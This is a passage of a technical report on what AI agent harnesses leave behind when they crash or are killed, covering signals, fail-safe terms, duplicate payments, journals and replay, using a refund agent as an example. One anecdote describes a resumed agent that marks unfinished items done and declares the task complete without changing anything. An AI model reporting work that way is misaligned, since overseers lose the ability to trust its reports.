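# Fail-safe and fail-deadly behaviour of AI agent harnesses when they crash or are killed

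## Agent harnesses, sudden termination and the meaning of fail-safe

An agent harness is the program that runs a language model in a loop and turns the model's text output into actions. It sends the model the conversation so far, reads the reply, runs any command or service request in it, and sends back the result. People use harnesses to edit code, order stock and move customers' money. Like all programs, harnesses sometimes stop without warning because a bug crashes them, the operating system kills them, or the machine they run on fails or is shut down.

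Sudden termination is an old problem in computing, and databases and payment systems have long had ways to handle it. Agents make it harder, partly because their tasks can last so long. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes a stock-ordering agent that waits two days for a manager to approve a price and then three weeks for the goods to arrive. It is not unusual for a process to restart in that time. Agents also do much of their work in other companies' systems, where the harness can't simply undo it.

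Safety engineers call a system fail-safe if its failure leaves things in a harmless condition. An agent that crashes or is killed meets this definition at some points in its work and falls far short of it at others, even though it can take no further action once it stops.

### The agent loop and where its state lives

People use the word "harness" loosely. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) proposes four conditions that a program must meet to count as one. It must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation. It must give the model tools that perceive and change some environment. It must manage what enters and leaves the model's context, the text the model can take into account at once. It must also include at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys. De Macedo distinguishes harnesses from agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build them. But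 a framework that itself runs the loop and keeps the state can crash in the same ways, so "harness" here includes such frameworks.

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes storing state, recovering from failures and deciding when execution may stop among a harness's duties. A harness crash therefore disables the component responsible for recovery, and another process has to resume from whatever the harness left behind.

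*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, the list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this shell command in this directory". The harness runs the command, appends the output to the conversation, and sends the conversation back to the model. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

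In that conversation the tool call and its output are separate records joined by a shared call ID. A crash between the two leaves a call with no output. The number of such calls a crash can leave depends on the harness. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide to building agents on its coding tool Claude Code, read-only tools can run in parallel, while tools that change something run one at a time. A crash there may interrupt several reads, which hardly matters, but normally only one write per loop.

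The state of a run is spread across the process's memory, the disk and outside services. Memory holds the current conversation, the partly received reply, the open network connections and any question currently on a user's screen, all of which are lost when the process ends. Codex cannot rely on the model's servers as a backup, because the model has only what the harness sends. Bolin explains that the harness resends the conversation with every request, which keeps each request independent of the last.

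State saved to disk can survive a crash. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a harness that writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine, and saves a snapshot of a file's contents before editing it. A new process can read all this and resume. The rest of the state is in payment ledgers, order databases, mailboxes and running deployments, and Anthropic warns that its snapshots cannot cover actions on remote systems. Rewinding a conversation to a point before a payment therefore does not reverse the payment.

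### A refund, step by step

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle returns, and a customer sends back an item that cost $80. The agent

1. looks up the order in the shop's database;
2. asks a member of staff to approve an $80 refund, and waits;
3. calls a payment service, which sends the money;
4. marks the order as refunded in the database;
5. emails the customer.

The lookup only reads data, so a restarted agent can safely repeat it. The approval may take anywhere from a minute to a weekend. The payment, the database update and the email are external effects, meaning that they change something outside the harness's own storage and the change remains after the harness stops.

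A crash between two steps can do damage even if every completed step worked correctly. If the harness crashes after refunding a customer but before updating the database, the order still shows an open return, and the next person or program to check it has good reason to pay again.

A crash during the payment step is worse. The harness sends the request, the service moves the money and returns a confirmation, and the harness records it. If the harness stops after sending the request but before recording the confirmation, a restarted harness can't tell from the files on disk whether the money moved. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) places this problem at the boundary between agent and tool, where the runtime may have only partial evidence of whether an effect occurred after a crash or a lost acknowledgment, and generally cannot roll the effect back.

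### How a harness stops running

Programs usually clean up as they exit. A harness might save the end of its transcript, stop the commands it had started and release its locks. Whether this clean-up code runs depends on what ended the process.

| What happens | Effect on the process | Does clean-up code run? |
|---|---|---|
| Unhandled exception | The error reaches the top of the program, which shuts down | Usually |
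| SIGTERM | The process receives a request to terminate | Only if the harness has a handler for it, and only while time remains |
| SIGKILL | The kernel ends the process at once | No |
| Out-of-memory kill | The kernel picks a process and ends it to free memory | No |
| Lost machine | Power, hardware or the virtual machine disappears | No |
| Closed laptop | The machine suspends and the process freezes | No, though the process continues on waking |

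An unhandled exception is the mildest case, because Python normally still runs the program's exit handlers, which are functions registered with the *atexit* module to run when the interpreter shuts down. The handlers do not run after a fatal error inside the interpreter, after a direct call to os._exit(), or when a signal that Python does not handle kills the program.

That last exclusion matters because a server may use a signal to shut down a harness in ordinary operation. Signals are short notices by which Linux and similar systems interrupt a process. According to the Linux manual's *signal(7)* page, SIGTERM, the termination signal, ends the process by default, though a program can install a handler that runs its own code instead. A harness with exit handlers but no SIGTERM handler will therefore clean up after a bug in testing but skip the whole clean-up when a server shuts it down with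 SIGTERM.

Programs often receive SIGTERM during ordinary operation. Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many machines, stops them by sending SIGTERM, waiting for a grace period of 30 seconds by default, and then sending SIGKILL to whatever is still running (Raveendran, 2024). Thirty seconds is normally enough to finish a payment request, but too short for a harness that is in the middle of an hour-long test suite or waiting for someone to return from lunch and approve a refund.

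A process cannot catch, block or ignore SIGKILL. The kernel code in *linux/mm/oom_kill.c*, by van Riel and Rientjes, kills a process when the machine is seriously short of memory. *OOM killer*, an unsigned set of technical notes on system-knowledge.pages.dev, describes how the kernel scores the processes and sends SIGKILL to the one with the highest score. The kernel may kill the harness even if a build that the agent started used up the memory.

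When a machine is lost, the harness receives no signal, and the local disk may be lost too, along with any transcript stored only there. Closing a laptop doesn't kill the process. The harness freezes mid-step and resumes when the lid opens, perhaps eight hours later, using network connections that the other side dropped long ago. If the harness runs on a remote server and the laptop only provides the terminal, the remote process may instead receive SIGHUP, the signal for a lost terminal, which ends it by default.

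Whoever started the agent may not find out about any of this. In Anthropic's toolkit, a run that reaches its turn or spending limit still produces a final result message giving the reason, but a process failure produces no result message.

In four of the six endings in the table, the harness cannot run any code before it stops, so it cannot rely on code that runs at shutdown for safety. It has to save whatever a successor needs to durable storage before the risky step begins, typically in a journal, which is an append-only record of what the harness set out to do and the results.

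### Fail-safe and related terms

The standard example of fail-safe design is the railway air brake. Air pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off. If the pipe splits or a carriage breaks loose, the pressure falls and the brakes go on by themselves. In the slides to their textbook on real-time systems, Burns and Wellings (2001) similarly define a fail-safe system as one that keeps its integrity but halts temporarily.

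Car engineers have used the term, and others like it, rather inconsistently and often with no definition at all, as Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found. Their own definitions start from the safe state, a state in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. For a given combination of faults *f*, they assign the system an operability *o(f)*:

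- *o(f)* = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function;
- *o(f)* = 0 if it is in a safe state and no longer provides its function;
- *o(f)* = −1 otherwise.

A system with the value 0 is fail-safe, meaning that it gives up its function and moves to a well-defined condition that keeps it in a safe state. A faulty system with the value 1 is fail-operational if it still performs at the level expected of a healthy one, and fail-degraded if it performs below that level. A system with the value −1 is fail-unsafe.

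Stolte and colleagues illustrate this with an electronically steered car that has two motors on the steering rack. When motor A fails, a mechanism ensures that it exerts no torque. If motor B can supply all the torque the car requires, the steering is fail-operational. If motor B is weaker but still adequate for safe driving, the steering is fail-degraded. Motor A itself is fail-safe in both cases, but its failure is harmless only because motor B can still steer the car. A crashed harness is much like motor A, but many deployments have no second component that can take over.

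A fail-fast part stops at the first sign of trouble instead of carrying on in a doubtful condition. A fuse, for example, melts when too much current flows. The term doesn't cover the consequences of stopping. A melted fuse protects the wiring but also cuts power to everything on the circuit, which may include a freezer.

Fail-open and fail-closed apply to things that let something through. A door whose magnetic lock releases in a power cut is fail-open, and people can escape a fire through it. A valve that a spring shuts when the power goes is fail-closed. For a harness, the terms concern the component that checks the agent's actions, and whether those actions go ahead or stop while the checker is down. The word "fail-safe" settles nothing here, since a fire marshal wants the door to unlock and a bank wants it to stay locked. (In access control, "fail-safe defaults" means refusing whatever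 nobody has expressly allowed, which is the bank's view.)

The term "fail-deadly" comes from nuclear strategy, where it describes a deterrent that retaliates if the command structure is lost. An example is a system that launches unless somebody keeps confirming that no attack has taken place. This is a dead man's switch, like the lever on a lawnmower that stops the blade when the user lets go, except that letting go triggers a launch. This report uses the term more broadly, for any setup in which losing a process causes harm or removes a restraint, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a setup is fail-deadly if a crash in the monitor that blocks dangerous commands lets every command through.

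### Safe against which hazard?

Stolte and colleagues report two qualifications from other fields that also apply to agents. Kopetz, writing on real-time systems, holds that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer that controls it. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts a component as fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and situation. For the refund agent, the controlled object is the customer's money and the shop's records, which may be in an unsafe state even when the process is dead.

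Somebody also has to define harm. The Code of Federal Regulations' *49 CFR part 236 subpart I PTC Systems* sets the legal definition for systems that automatically stop trains in the United States. It describes a safe state as one that, when the system fails, cannot cause death, injury, occupational illness or damage to equipment, among other losses. Delay is not on the list, so a stationary train is usually in a safe state. A shop has to write its own list, which for a refund might include paying twice, paying without approval, not paying, and leaving the customer uninformed.

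Stopping before the payment request goes out protects against paying twice and paying without approval, because no money has moved. Someone can start again in the morning, but if nobody notices the crash, the customer never gets the $80. Stopping at that point is therefore a reasonable safe state for a shop that mostly fears wrong payments, provided that something restarts the work.

Suppose the same harness is running a database migration, moving customer records from an old table layout to a new one. Halfway through, some records are in the old form and some in the new, and the shop's website may not work properly. The harness can safely finish the migration or undo it, but it can't safely stop partway. Or suppose the agent switches off the checkout service for maintenance, planning to switch it back on ten minutes later. The plan exists only in the agent's conversation, so if the harness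 crashes or is killed, the checkout stays off until a person notices. This is fail-deadly in the wide sense, and a fail-fast harness makes it worse by stopping more readily. Builders of industrial machines face the same difficulty, and their standards classify stops by whether the power goes off at once or only after a controlled halt.

### At most once, at least once, exactly once

A harness that restarts and finds a refund whose outcome is unknown needs a rule for what to do next. Three guarantees about how many times an action takes effect are in common use.

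Under at-most-once, the harness never resends a call that may already have gone out, so the customer gets $80 or nothing. Under at-least-once, the harness resends until it has recorded a confirmation. If it eventually restarts and the service accepts the request, the customer gets $80, or $160 if the first payment had already gone through, or more if the harness crashes repeatedly before recording a confirmation. Exactly-once means a single payment of $80 regardless of crashes. The harness can't guarantee this alone, because its records look the same whether or not the money moved. The payment service has to help, for example by recognising a repeated request or answering a query about what happened to the original.

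The weaker guarantees are often good enough, but the payment needs a stronger one. At-least-once execution is harmless for marking the order as refunded, because marking it again changes nothing, and a duplicate email is only slightly embarrassing.

*Nexus* (2026), a paper on a system for running agents across cloud servers and devices, reports a test of what happens when an agent crashes after an outside service has committed an action but before the agent's code has returned from that step. The researchers crashed the agent at this point in the third stage of a six-stage task, and compared four recovery configurations over 24 runs. Without a journal, the restarted agent repeated the earlier stages. With what they call a guarded journal, it paused at the step whose result was unknown. No further effect appeared for at least thirty seconds, until the caller explicitly asked for a retry and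 accepted the risk of a repeat.

All 24 runs eventually produced the correct final output, but the outside service held 174 records of effects. If each stage leaves one record, 24 clean runs would have left 144, so about 30 effects were repeats that checking the agent's answers would not have revealed.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) allows a worker recovering from this kind of crash three responses: return the result already on record, bring the outside system to the same end state, or stop and report that the state is unknown. The worker may not silently guess whether the action took effect. An at-most-once harness makes such a guess if it skips the refund and then emails the customer that the money is on its way. An at-least-once harness also makes one if it pays again without checking whether the first refund went through.

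## A tool call cut off by a crash

A refund call has six steps and normally takes a second or two. The harness records in its journal that it is about to refund $80 on an order, then sends the request to the payment service. The service commits the payment, which moves the money. The harness receives the reply, records the result in the journal, and adds the result to the conversation so that the model can act on it.

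A crash can happen before, between or after any of these. The table shows what follows under two crude rules. Under blind retry, the restarted harness sends the refund again. Under blind skip, it treats the refund as done and moves on to the order record and the email.

| Where the crash falls | The money | The journal | Blind retry | Blind skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the harness records its intent | Has not moved | Nothing | One refund | No refund |
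| After the intent, before sending | Has not moved | Intent only | One refund | No refund |
| After sending, before the service commits | Has not moved, but still may | Intent only | One or two refunds | One refund or none |
| After the commit, before the reply arrives | Has moved | Intent only | Two refunds | One refund |
| After the reply, before the harness records it | Has moved | Intent only | Two refunds | One refund |
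| After the record, before the model gets the result | Has moved | Intent and result | Two refunds | One refund |

Two of these cases are easy. If the harness always writes its intent to the journal before it sends a call (databases call this write-ahead logging), an empty journal means the call was not sent. If the journal contains a result, the harness only has to pass it to the model. Without that result, the model may request the refund again, and the harness may treat the request as a new call.

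In the other four cases, the journal holds an intent and no result, whether the customer has $80 or nothing. The worst case is a crash after sending and before the commit, because the request may still be on its way. Checking with the payment service doesn't settle it, because *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) found that reading back cannot reveal what will happen to a request still in flight.

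Changing the order of steps, for instance by marking the refund as done before sending it, only replaces double payments with missing ones. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Safe to Resume?* by testing both orders on 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. They injected a failure between the action and the record of it, then let the framework recover in its usual way from the latest checkpoint. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the action came first, typically by repeating an action that had already happened, and in 93 when the record came first, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. The injected failure always fell between the two steps, so these figures don't measure how often real crashes happen there.

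Some frameworks retry an interrupted tool call without checking whether it already took effect, and their documentation says so. *Resume stopped agents*, a guide to Google's Agent Development Kit, describes an agent that finishes tools A and B and fails during tool C. On resuming, the framework restores the results of A and B and runs C again. The guide warns that tools may therefore run more than once, and advises developers to add their own check for duplicates to tools that make purchases. Without such a check, a refund agent that crashed after issuing a refund but before recording it could issue the refund again.

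### What a restarted harness can conclude

A harness can at least separate calls that certainly never left the machine from calls that may have. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime built around this distinction. The runtime first prepares a call in a single database transaction, which rechecks the agent's permission, reserves any budget and records the intent before any code that contacts the outside service runs. It then checks the permission once more and sends the request. Finally, it records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown.

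After a crash, the runtime distinguishes three cases:

- **There is no stored intent.** The runtime never contacted the service for this operation.
- **There is an intent, and the runtime can certify that sending had not begun.** It repairs its local records, abandons the intent and releases whatever it had reserved.
- **Sending may have begun.** The outcome stays unknown. The runtime keeps any one-time permission spent, charges the budget conservatively where necessary, and does not send the request again.

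Zhang's rule for the last case is that a missing reply, a timeout or the death of the process is never evidence that the call did not run. If the developer has supplied a way to request a receipt from the service, the runtime may use it to find out whether the call ran. Otherwise, the call remains pending.

Zhang tested the recovery code by crashing worker processes at six points in the protocol, while a separate ledger on disk recorded what the simulated provider had done. To pass, a restarted runtime had to make no more than one provider call, leave unknown work marked for attention, and reach the same state again on a second restart. All six cases passed. Six crash points can't show that the runtime survives every crash, but they test the rule where a careless implementation would break it.

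The second case needs more care than it seems to. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a paper on a control system for company agents, divides a call more finely, with separate steps for claiming the work, obtaining a credential and authorising the request. It traces five crash intervals through the system's code, without crash tests, and notes that a call marked as claimed but not dispatched may still go out, because the process that claimed it could be alive. For example, if the harness is on a laptop that has been closed, a replacement might find the call unsent, abandon it and issue the refund itself. The laptop might then wake and send the original. Zhang's runtime guards against this by letting only one process at a time open its store.

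Resending a call is less dangerous if the service suppresses duplicates, but the harness still needs to find out whether the first call took effect. In fault-injection tests, *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) found that removing only the step that queries the service after a failure left uncertain outcomes unresolved. Even if nobody plans to send a refund again, a shop needs to know whether the first one went through to decide whether to mark the order as refunded.

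### Stop, retry or send anyway

A harness that refuses to guess still needs a policy for the calls it can't resolve. Jiang, Pan and Wu (2026), in *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows*, work this out for a platform on which a model writes short programs that call paid services, such as image generators. The platform records each attempt before sending it. Proposition 5 of their paper considers a process that dies with *k* calls in flight, and compares three policies:

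- **Stop.** An attempt without a result raises an error on restart, and the run waits for an operator. None of the *k* calls repeats silently. This is the platform's default.
- **Abandon and retry.** The operator declares the attempt abandoned and lets the call run again. If the service had completed the calls and the crash destroyed only the results, up to *k* effects happen twice per crash. The platform records the operator's decision.
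- **Send anyway.** The harness sends the call even when it could not record the attempt. The proposition gives no bound on duplicates here and makes the limit the operator's responsibility.

For a harness that runs tools with side effects one at a time, *k* is normally 1. If a single process is refunding 20 customers in parallel, *k* is 20, and a crash followed by careless retries could cost the shop an extra $1,600. The bound applies to each crash separately, so another crash during the retries can add to the total.

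Sending a call without recording it keeps customers from waiting when the journal's disk is full, but it undermines the easiest inference in the table, that a missing intent means nothing was sent. That inference holds only if the harness never sends a call without writing to the journal. If the harness sends an unrecorded refund and then crashes, its replacement finds no intent, concludes that nothing went out, and pays again without anybody having decided to.

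Jiang and colleagues tested the stopping policy with real process kills. In one case, a child process recorded an attempt and then sent itself SIGKILL. In another, three threads each recorded an attempt before the process died. Across five cases, the platform detected every unresolved attempt before making a new call, and it blocked all three parallel attempts. When the researchers supplied the missing result, the platform returned it without calling the service. When they abandoned an attempt, the platform made the call once and reused the result on the next restart.

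The platform is less strict about timeouts. In a test with a live image provider, the client gave up after a hundredth of a second, though the provider might still have completed the request. The platform ran the call again and recorded the possible duplicate. Zhang's rule would have left the call's outcome marked as unknown. The risk of a duplicate is probably acceptable for an image costing a few cents, but a refund harness that behaved this way could pay twice whenever the payment service was slow to reply.

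Asking a person whether to retry helps only if they first check whether the action already happened. In the crash test in *Nexus*, the outside service had always acted before the agent died. All six runs with the guarded journal produced a duplicate once the caller asked for a retry. Six runs without a journal produced 18 duplicates. Another six, in which a setting marked the action as safe to replay although the service did not recognise repeats, produced six duplicates. Only the runs that combined a journal with a service that recognised repeats produced none.

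Meanwhile, the harness has to hold back whatever depends on the answer. *HGC* (2026), which sets rules for organisations that switch from one agent provider to another, requires the host system to block other actions that might conflict with the one whose outcome is unknown. By default, this covers every governed action in the same run. A separately authorised query to the payment ledger may go ahead because it neither repeats the refund nor relies on its success, but the email telling the customer that the money is on its way must wait. An authorised person can release particular work early, but the host must record who did so and on what evidence, and the refund's outcome stays marked as unknown. A deliberate second payment needs its own authorisation and a link to the original.

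The model also needs an accurate account of the interrupted call. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sorts the ways a tool call can end into 13 classes, and separates calls that never ran from calls whose outcome a crash left unknown. When the outcome is unknown, the harness instructs the model to check before repeating the call. The person watching, however, sees a row marked as failed. That is a poor label for a payment that may have gone through, since an employee who reads "failed" may well send the $80 by hand.

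A misleading record can also lead a model to skip work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* relates a practitioner's account of an agent that resumed with a nearly completed task list and no unfinished edits in its workspace. The earlier attempt had changed nothing. The resumed agent ticked off the remaining items, also without changing anything, and declared the task complete. This is one anecdote, but the refund agent could easily do the same if "issue refund" were already ticked on its list.

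### Restarting with a different supplier

The discussion so far has assumed one payment service, but many businesses have two. Switching to the second can be a mistake after a crash, even though it is usually good practice when the first service fails.

*Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) studies a runtime that chooses among several suppliers of the same service. The runtime tries another supplier after a definite failure, in which the first supplier certifies that it did not act. If the outcome of a call with external effects is unknown, the runtime records which supplier it used and stops.

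This caution can leave requests unfinished even when retrying them would be safe. Waghmare and Sufi simulated 50 variants of a request that timed out before the supplier acted, and 50 of one that timed out afterwards. A policy of always trying the next supplier completed the first 50 safely but duplicated all of the second 50. Their runtime produced no duplicates across suppliers, but it left the first 50 unfinished because it couldn't distinguish the two kinds of timeout.

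They then tested what happens when the runtime itself dies. They ended the worker process with Python's os._exit(), which skips the exit handlers, at one of three points: before the effect, after the effect but before the reply, or after the runtime had the reply but before the caller did. The runtime kept its records either in memory or in a file that it forced to disk. Suppliers either deduplicated requests, recognising a repeat and not acting on it again, or did not. The replacement process always started with the supplier order reversed, so it preferred supplier B instead of A. Five repetitions of each combination made 60 episodes.

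| Process ended | Runtime's records | Duplicates, suppliers deduplicate | Duplicates, suppliers do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the effect | Memory | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Before the effect | Disk | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| After the effect, before the reply | Memory | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| After the effect, before the reply | Disk | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| After the reply, before the caller had it | Memory | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
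| After the reply, before the caller had it | Disk | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

All 60 episodes eventually reported success, but 25 contained a duplicate. This proportion is not an estimate of the risk from a crash, because the researchers chose the mix of conditions, used scripted requests with no language model, and got the same result in all five repetitions of each combination. Comparing the conditions is more useful, and shows that deduplication made no difference when records were kept in memory.

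This happens because each supplier has a record of only its own requests. Suppose supplier A sends the customer $80 and then the harness crashes. The new harness has no record of A and sends the same request, with the same identifier, to supplier B. B has never received that identifier, so it correctly treats the request as new and sends another $80. Neither supplier can detect the duplicate from its own records.

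A harness can avoid this by writing the supplier's name to disk before it sends the request, and going back to that supplier after a restart. If A is down, the refund has to wait, even if B is working. The disk record only prevents a second payment through B, so A must also deduplicate requests to prevent a second payment through A. Where the suppliers did not deduplicate, the runtime with records on disk returned to the right one but still paid twice in all five episodes. The extra writing takes little time, raising the median time for a call from about 0.20 to 0.42 milliseconds on the researchers' workstation.

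### How many calls end up in doubt

Whether an operator should care depends partly on how often crashes happen between sending a request and recording its result. If a harness makes *N* calls, each call spends *w* seconds in that interval, and each worker process crashes *r* times per second on average, the expected number of calls with unknown outcomes is *N* × *w* × *r*.

Suppose each worker crashes once a day, which is 1/86,400 per second, and the gap lasts two seconds. For 100,000 calls,

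100,000 × 2 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 2.3.

The 100,000 calls spend a total of 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days, in the gap, and there is one crash a day. The number of workers sharing the calls doesn't matter. If crashes occur independently and at random, the chance that at least one call has an unknown outcome is about 90 percent.

Blindly retrying $80 refunds would cost at most about $185 in expected duplicates on $8 million of refunds, if no retry also crashed. But stopping for an operator would take little work, since somebody would have to look up only two or three payments. A shop that issues 100 refunds a day would face one such look-up about every 14 months. At a million calls a day, there would be about 23 daily, and automatic queries to the payment service would start to look worthwhile.

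The estimate depends on the length of the gap. If each call starts a deployment that takes ten minutes, the same crash rate leaves about 690 unknown outcomes in 100,000 calls. The estimate also assumes that crashes are independent of the calls, which is sometimes false. A planned shutdown that gives the harness 30 seconds to finish should rarely interrupt a two-second payment, but a reply large enough to exhaust the harness's memory will kill it just after the effect has happened. If the harness restarts automatically and retries, it may crash at the same point every time, and each attempt may send the customer another $80.

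## Logs, checkpoints and replay

A journal can flag a refund whose outcome is unknown. If it also holds the order details, the approval and the model's replies, a new process can resume the run close to where the old one stopped, without asking staff to approve the same $80 again. Databases have used logs to recover from crashes for decades. Agent harnesses borrow much of the method, but one part doesn't carry over because a database only has to repair its own data.

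### How a database recovers from a crash

A database stores its data in blocks called pages. It changes the pages in memory and writes them back to disk later, so after a crash the disk can contain some changes from unfinished work and lack some from finished work. *ARIES* (1992), by Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, describes a method for repairing the data, which IBM built to varying degrees into DB2 and several other systems.

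The method depends on the write-ahead rule. Before a changed page overwrites the old version on disk, the log record describing the change must be in storage that survives a crash. A transaction is a group of changes that must all take effect or all fail. It counts as committed only when its log records are in that storage too. Log records are numbered in increasing order, and each page stores the number of the latest record applied to it.

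Suppose the shop's database is running two transactions. One marks the order as refunded. The other books the returned item back into stock, by raising the stock count and then marking a shelf as occupied. The power fails when the log looks like this:

| Record | Transaction | Logged change | Page | Number on the disk copy of the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | Checkpoint, nothing in progress | – | – |
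| 20 | Refund | Order: open → refunded | A | 5 |
| 30 | Stock | Count: 12 → 13 | B | 30 |
| 40 | Refund | Commit | – | – |
| 50 | Stock | Shelf: empty → occupied | C | 8 |

Only page B reached the disk after its change, so the disk has the new stock count from an unfinished transaction but lacks the refund mark from a committed one.

Recovery makes three passes over the log. The analysis pass reads forward from the last checkpoint to find which transactions were unfinished and which pages may be out of date. Here the stock transaction has no commit record, and any of the three pages could be out of date.

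The redo pass reads forward again and repeats every logged change that is missing from the disk, including those of the unfinished transaction. Page A carries the number 5, which is lower than 20, so the database marks the order as refunded. It skips record 30 because page B already carries that number, and it applies record 50 to page C. The database is now back in the state it was in when the power failed.

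The undo pass then reverses the unfinished transaction, starting with its latest change. The database empties the shelf and logs this in a new record, 60, which points to record 30 as the next change to reverse. It then sets the stock count back to 12 and logs that as record 70. If the power fails again just after record 60, the next recovery empties the shelf again if necessary and moves on to the stock count. It never undoes a reversal, so repeated crashes don't make the log grow without limit.

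Recovery can itself crash, so its operations must be safe to repeat. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, calls such operations restartable. They compare version numbers before changing anything and do nothing if the change is already there.

### Actions that a log cannot redo or undo

The comparison works because the database controls its pages and can write a change and its number together. An email in the customer's inbox has no such number for the harness to check. If the harness redid every logged action, it would send the email twice, and it could not undo an email it had already sent.

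Gray sorts actions by how recovery handles them. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a scratch file, need no recovery. Protected actions, such as ordinary database changes, can be undone or redone. Real actions, such as paying out cash, cannot be undone. Gray illustrates this with Theseus, who unwound a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string was a log that let him undo his journey, but not his killing of the Minotaur.

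In the refund run, the order update is a protected action, while the payment and the email are real actions. Gray's remedy is to delay real actions until the transaction is certain to commit. This suits a cash machine better than an agent, which often needs the result of one action before it can choose the next. *LogAct* (2026) makes a similar point about durable workflow systems, where the developer is expected to define the steps in advance and write an action to reverse each one. An agent's steps are chosen by a model during the run, and many of them have no prepared reversal.

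*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, uses the term "output-commit problem" for the difficulty, in distributed systems, of releasing output that cannot be taken back. A printer cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine cannot recover the notes it has handed out. Before a program sends output to the outside world, it must therefore make sure that a restart can recover the state that produced the output. The outside world may also be unable to supply an input again, so programs usually save each input before using it.

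Before it contacts the payment service, the harness has to save the order details, the approval and the model's reply requesting the refund, along with a record of the intended payment. If it logs only "refund $80" and keeps the reply and the approval in memory, the new process after a crash will find a record of the intended payment but none of its approval. If it then gives the case to the model again, the model might decide to send a replacement item instead, and the customer could end up with both the refund and the replacement.

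Elnozahy and colleagues distinguish pessimistic from optimistic logging. In pessimistic logging, a program waits for these records to reach stable storage before anyone outside sees the consequences. In optimistic logging, it carries on while the records are being written, which is faster, but a crash can destroy the record of something that others have already acted on. A harness has little to gain from optimistic logging, because Waghmare and Sufi's disk records added only about a fifth of a millisecond to each call, and a model typically takes seconds to reply.

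Even a careful log does not show whether an interrupted payment went through. In *L3M* (2026), the harness derives everything the model sees from a log, which lets it recover the conversation but not the outcome of an interrupted call.

### Replaying the refund run

In durable execution, a runtime does this logging and recovery for the developer. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* explains that the runtime records the result of each step that interacts with the outside world. After a failure, the runtime runs the program again from the start and skips the steps that have already finished.

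Suppose the refund agent crashes during the payment, leaving this journal:

1. Model reply: look up the order.
2. Order lookup: one item, returned, $80.
3. Model reply: ask for approval of an $80 refund.
4. Approval: granted.
5. Model reply: call the payment service for $80.
6. Payment: started, no result.

A new process starts the program at its first line. When the program calls the model, the runtime returns the reply recorded in entry 1 without contacting the model. Based on that reply, the program looks up the order, and the runtime returns entry 2 without querying the database. The approval comes from entry 4, so nobody has to give it again. The original run may have waited a weekend for it, but the replay gets it almost immediately.

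Running the program from the beginning rebuilds its variables and its position in the code, which existed only in memory and aren't in the journal. If the same code receives the same results in the same order, it reaches the same position with the same variables.

At entry 6 the runtime has no result to return, so many runtimes make the call again. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) reports that Temporal, a widely used durable execution system, guarantees that such steps run at least once and leaves it to the developer to make repeats harmless. Without that precaution, a refund agent on Temporal could replay the first five steps correctly, then repeat the sixth and pay the customer twice.

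Each journal entry must contain enough to replace the original call. *AgentRewind* (2026) stores one line for each model or tool call, with an identifier and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the input. For a model call, it also stores the messages sent, the model's settings, the tool descriptions and the reply. For a tool call, it also stores the arguments and the returned value or error.

### Why the model's replies must be in the journal

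Replay works only if the program takes the same path as before. This requires the log to record every unpredictable event and the program to always behave the same way between those events. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the piecewise deterministic assumption.

The model is the main source of unpredictability in an agent because it can reply differently to the same prompt. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) contrasts Temporal, which can replay exactly because its workflow code is deterministic, with an agent that moves to a new process and calls its model again. Suppose the refund agent did this at entry 3, and the model's new reply was to check the customer's earlier returns before seeking approval. The next entry in the journal is still an approval. A strict runtime would stop at the mismatch, but one that didn't check for it would return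 the approval as though it were the customer's history.

Reading the clock can cause the same problem. If the program checks whether an order is still within its 30-day return period, it may get "yes" on Friday and "no" when it replays on Monday. Either the runtime must record the time it supplied, or the program must get the time in a step whose result is saved in the journal. Saving model replies also saves money, because the shop would otherwise pay for the same tokens again after each crash.

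A reply cut off by a crash can't be replayed, because the harness never received all of it. Earendil's *Pi Durable* (2026) introduces a harness built to survive crashes. After such a crash, the harness resends the request and keeps the partial reply in the transcript, marked as aborted. This is safe as long as the harness had not started to act on a tool call in the partial reply.

A crash during a write may also damage the journal by leaving half a line at the end of the file, a corner case that *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists. If the old process always finished writing the intent before sending the call, a new process can discard a partial intent line, because the call was never sent. A partial result line is more serious because the call was sent and its outcome is again unknown.

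Two processes writing to the same journal can also corrupt it, for example when a frozen laptop wakes after its replacement has started. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* compares two defences. A lock file that names the journal's owner is simple, but it remains after a crash, and taking over the stale lock can go wrong if two processes try at once. A lease expires unless its owner renews it, so it leaves no stale lock, but it requires a check at every write.

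### When the code changes during a run

If a run waits a week for an approval, the program may well have been updated by the time the run resumes. Replay then gives the new code results that were recorded under the old version.

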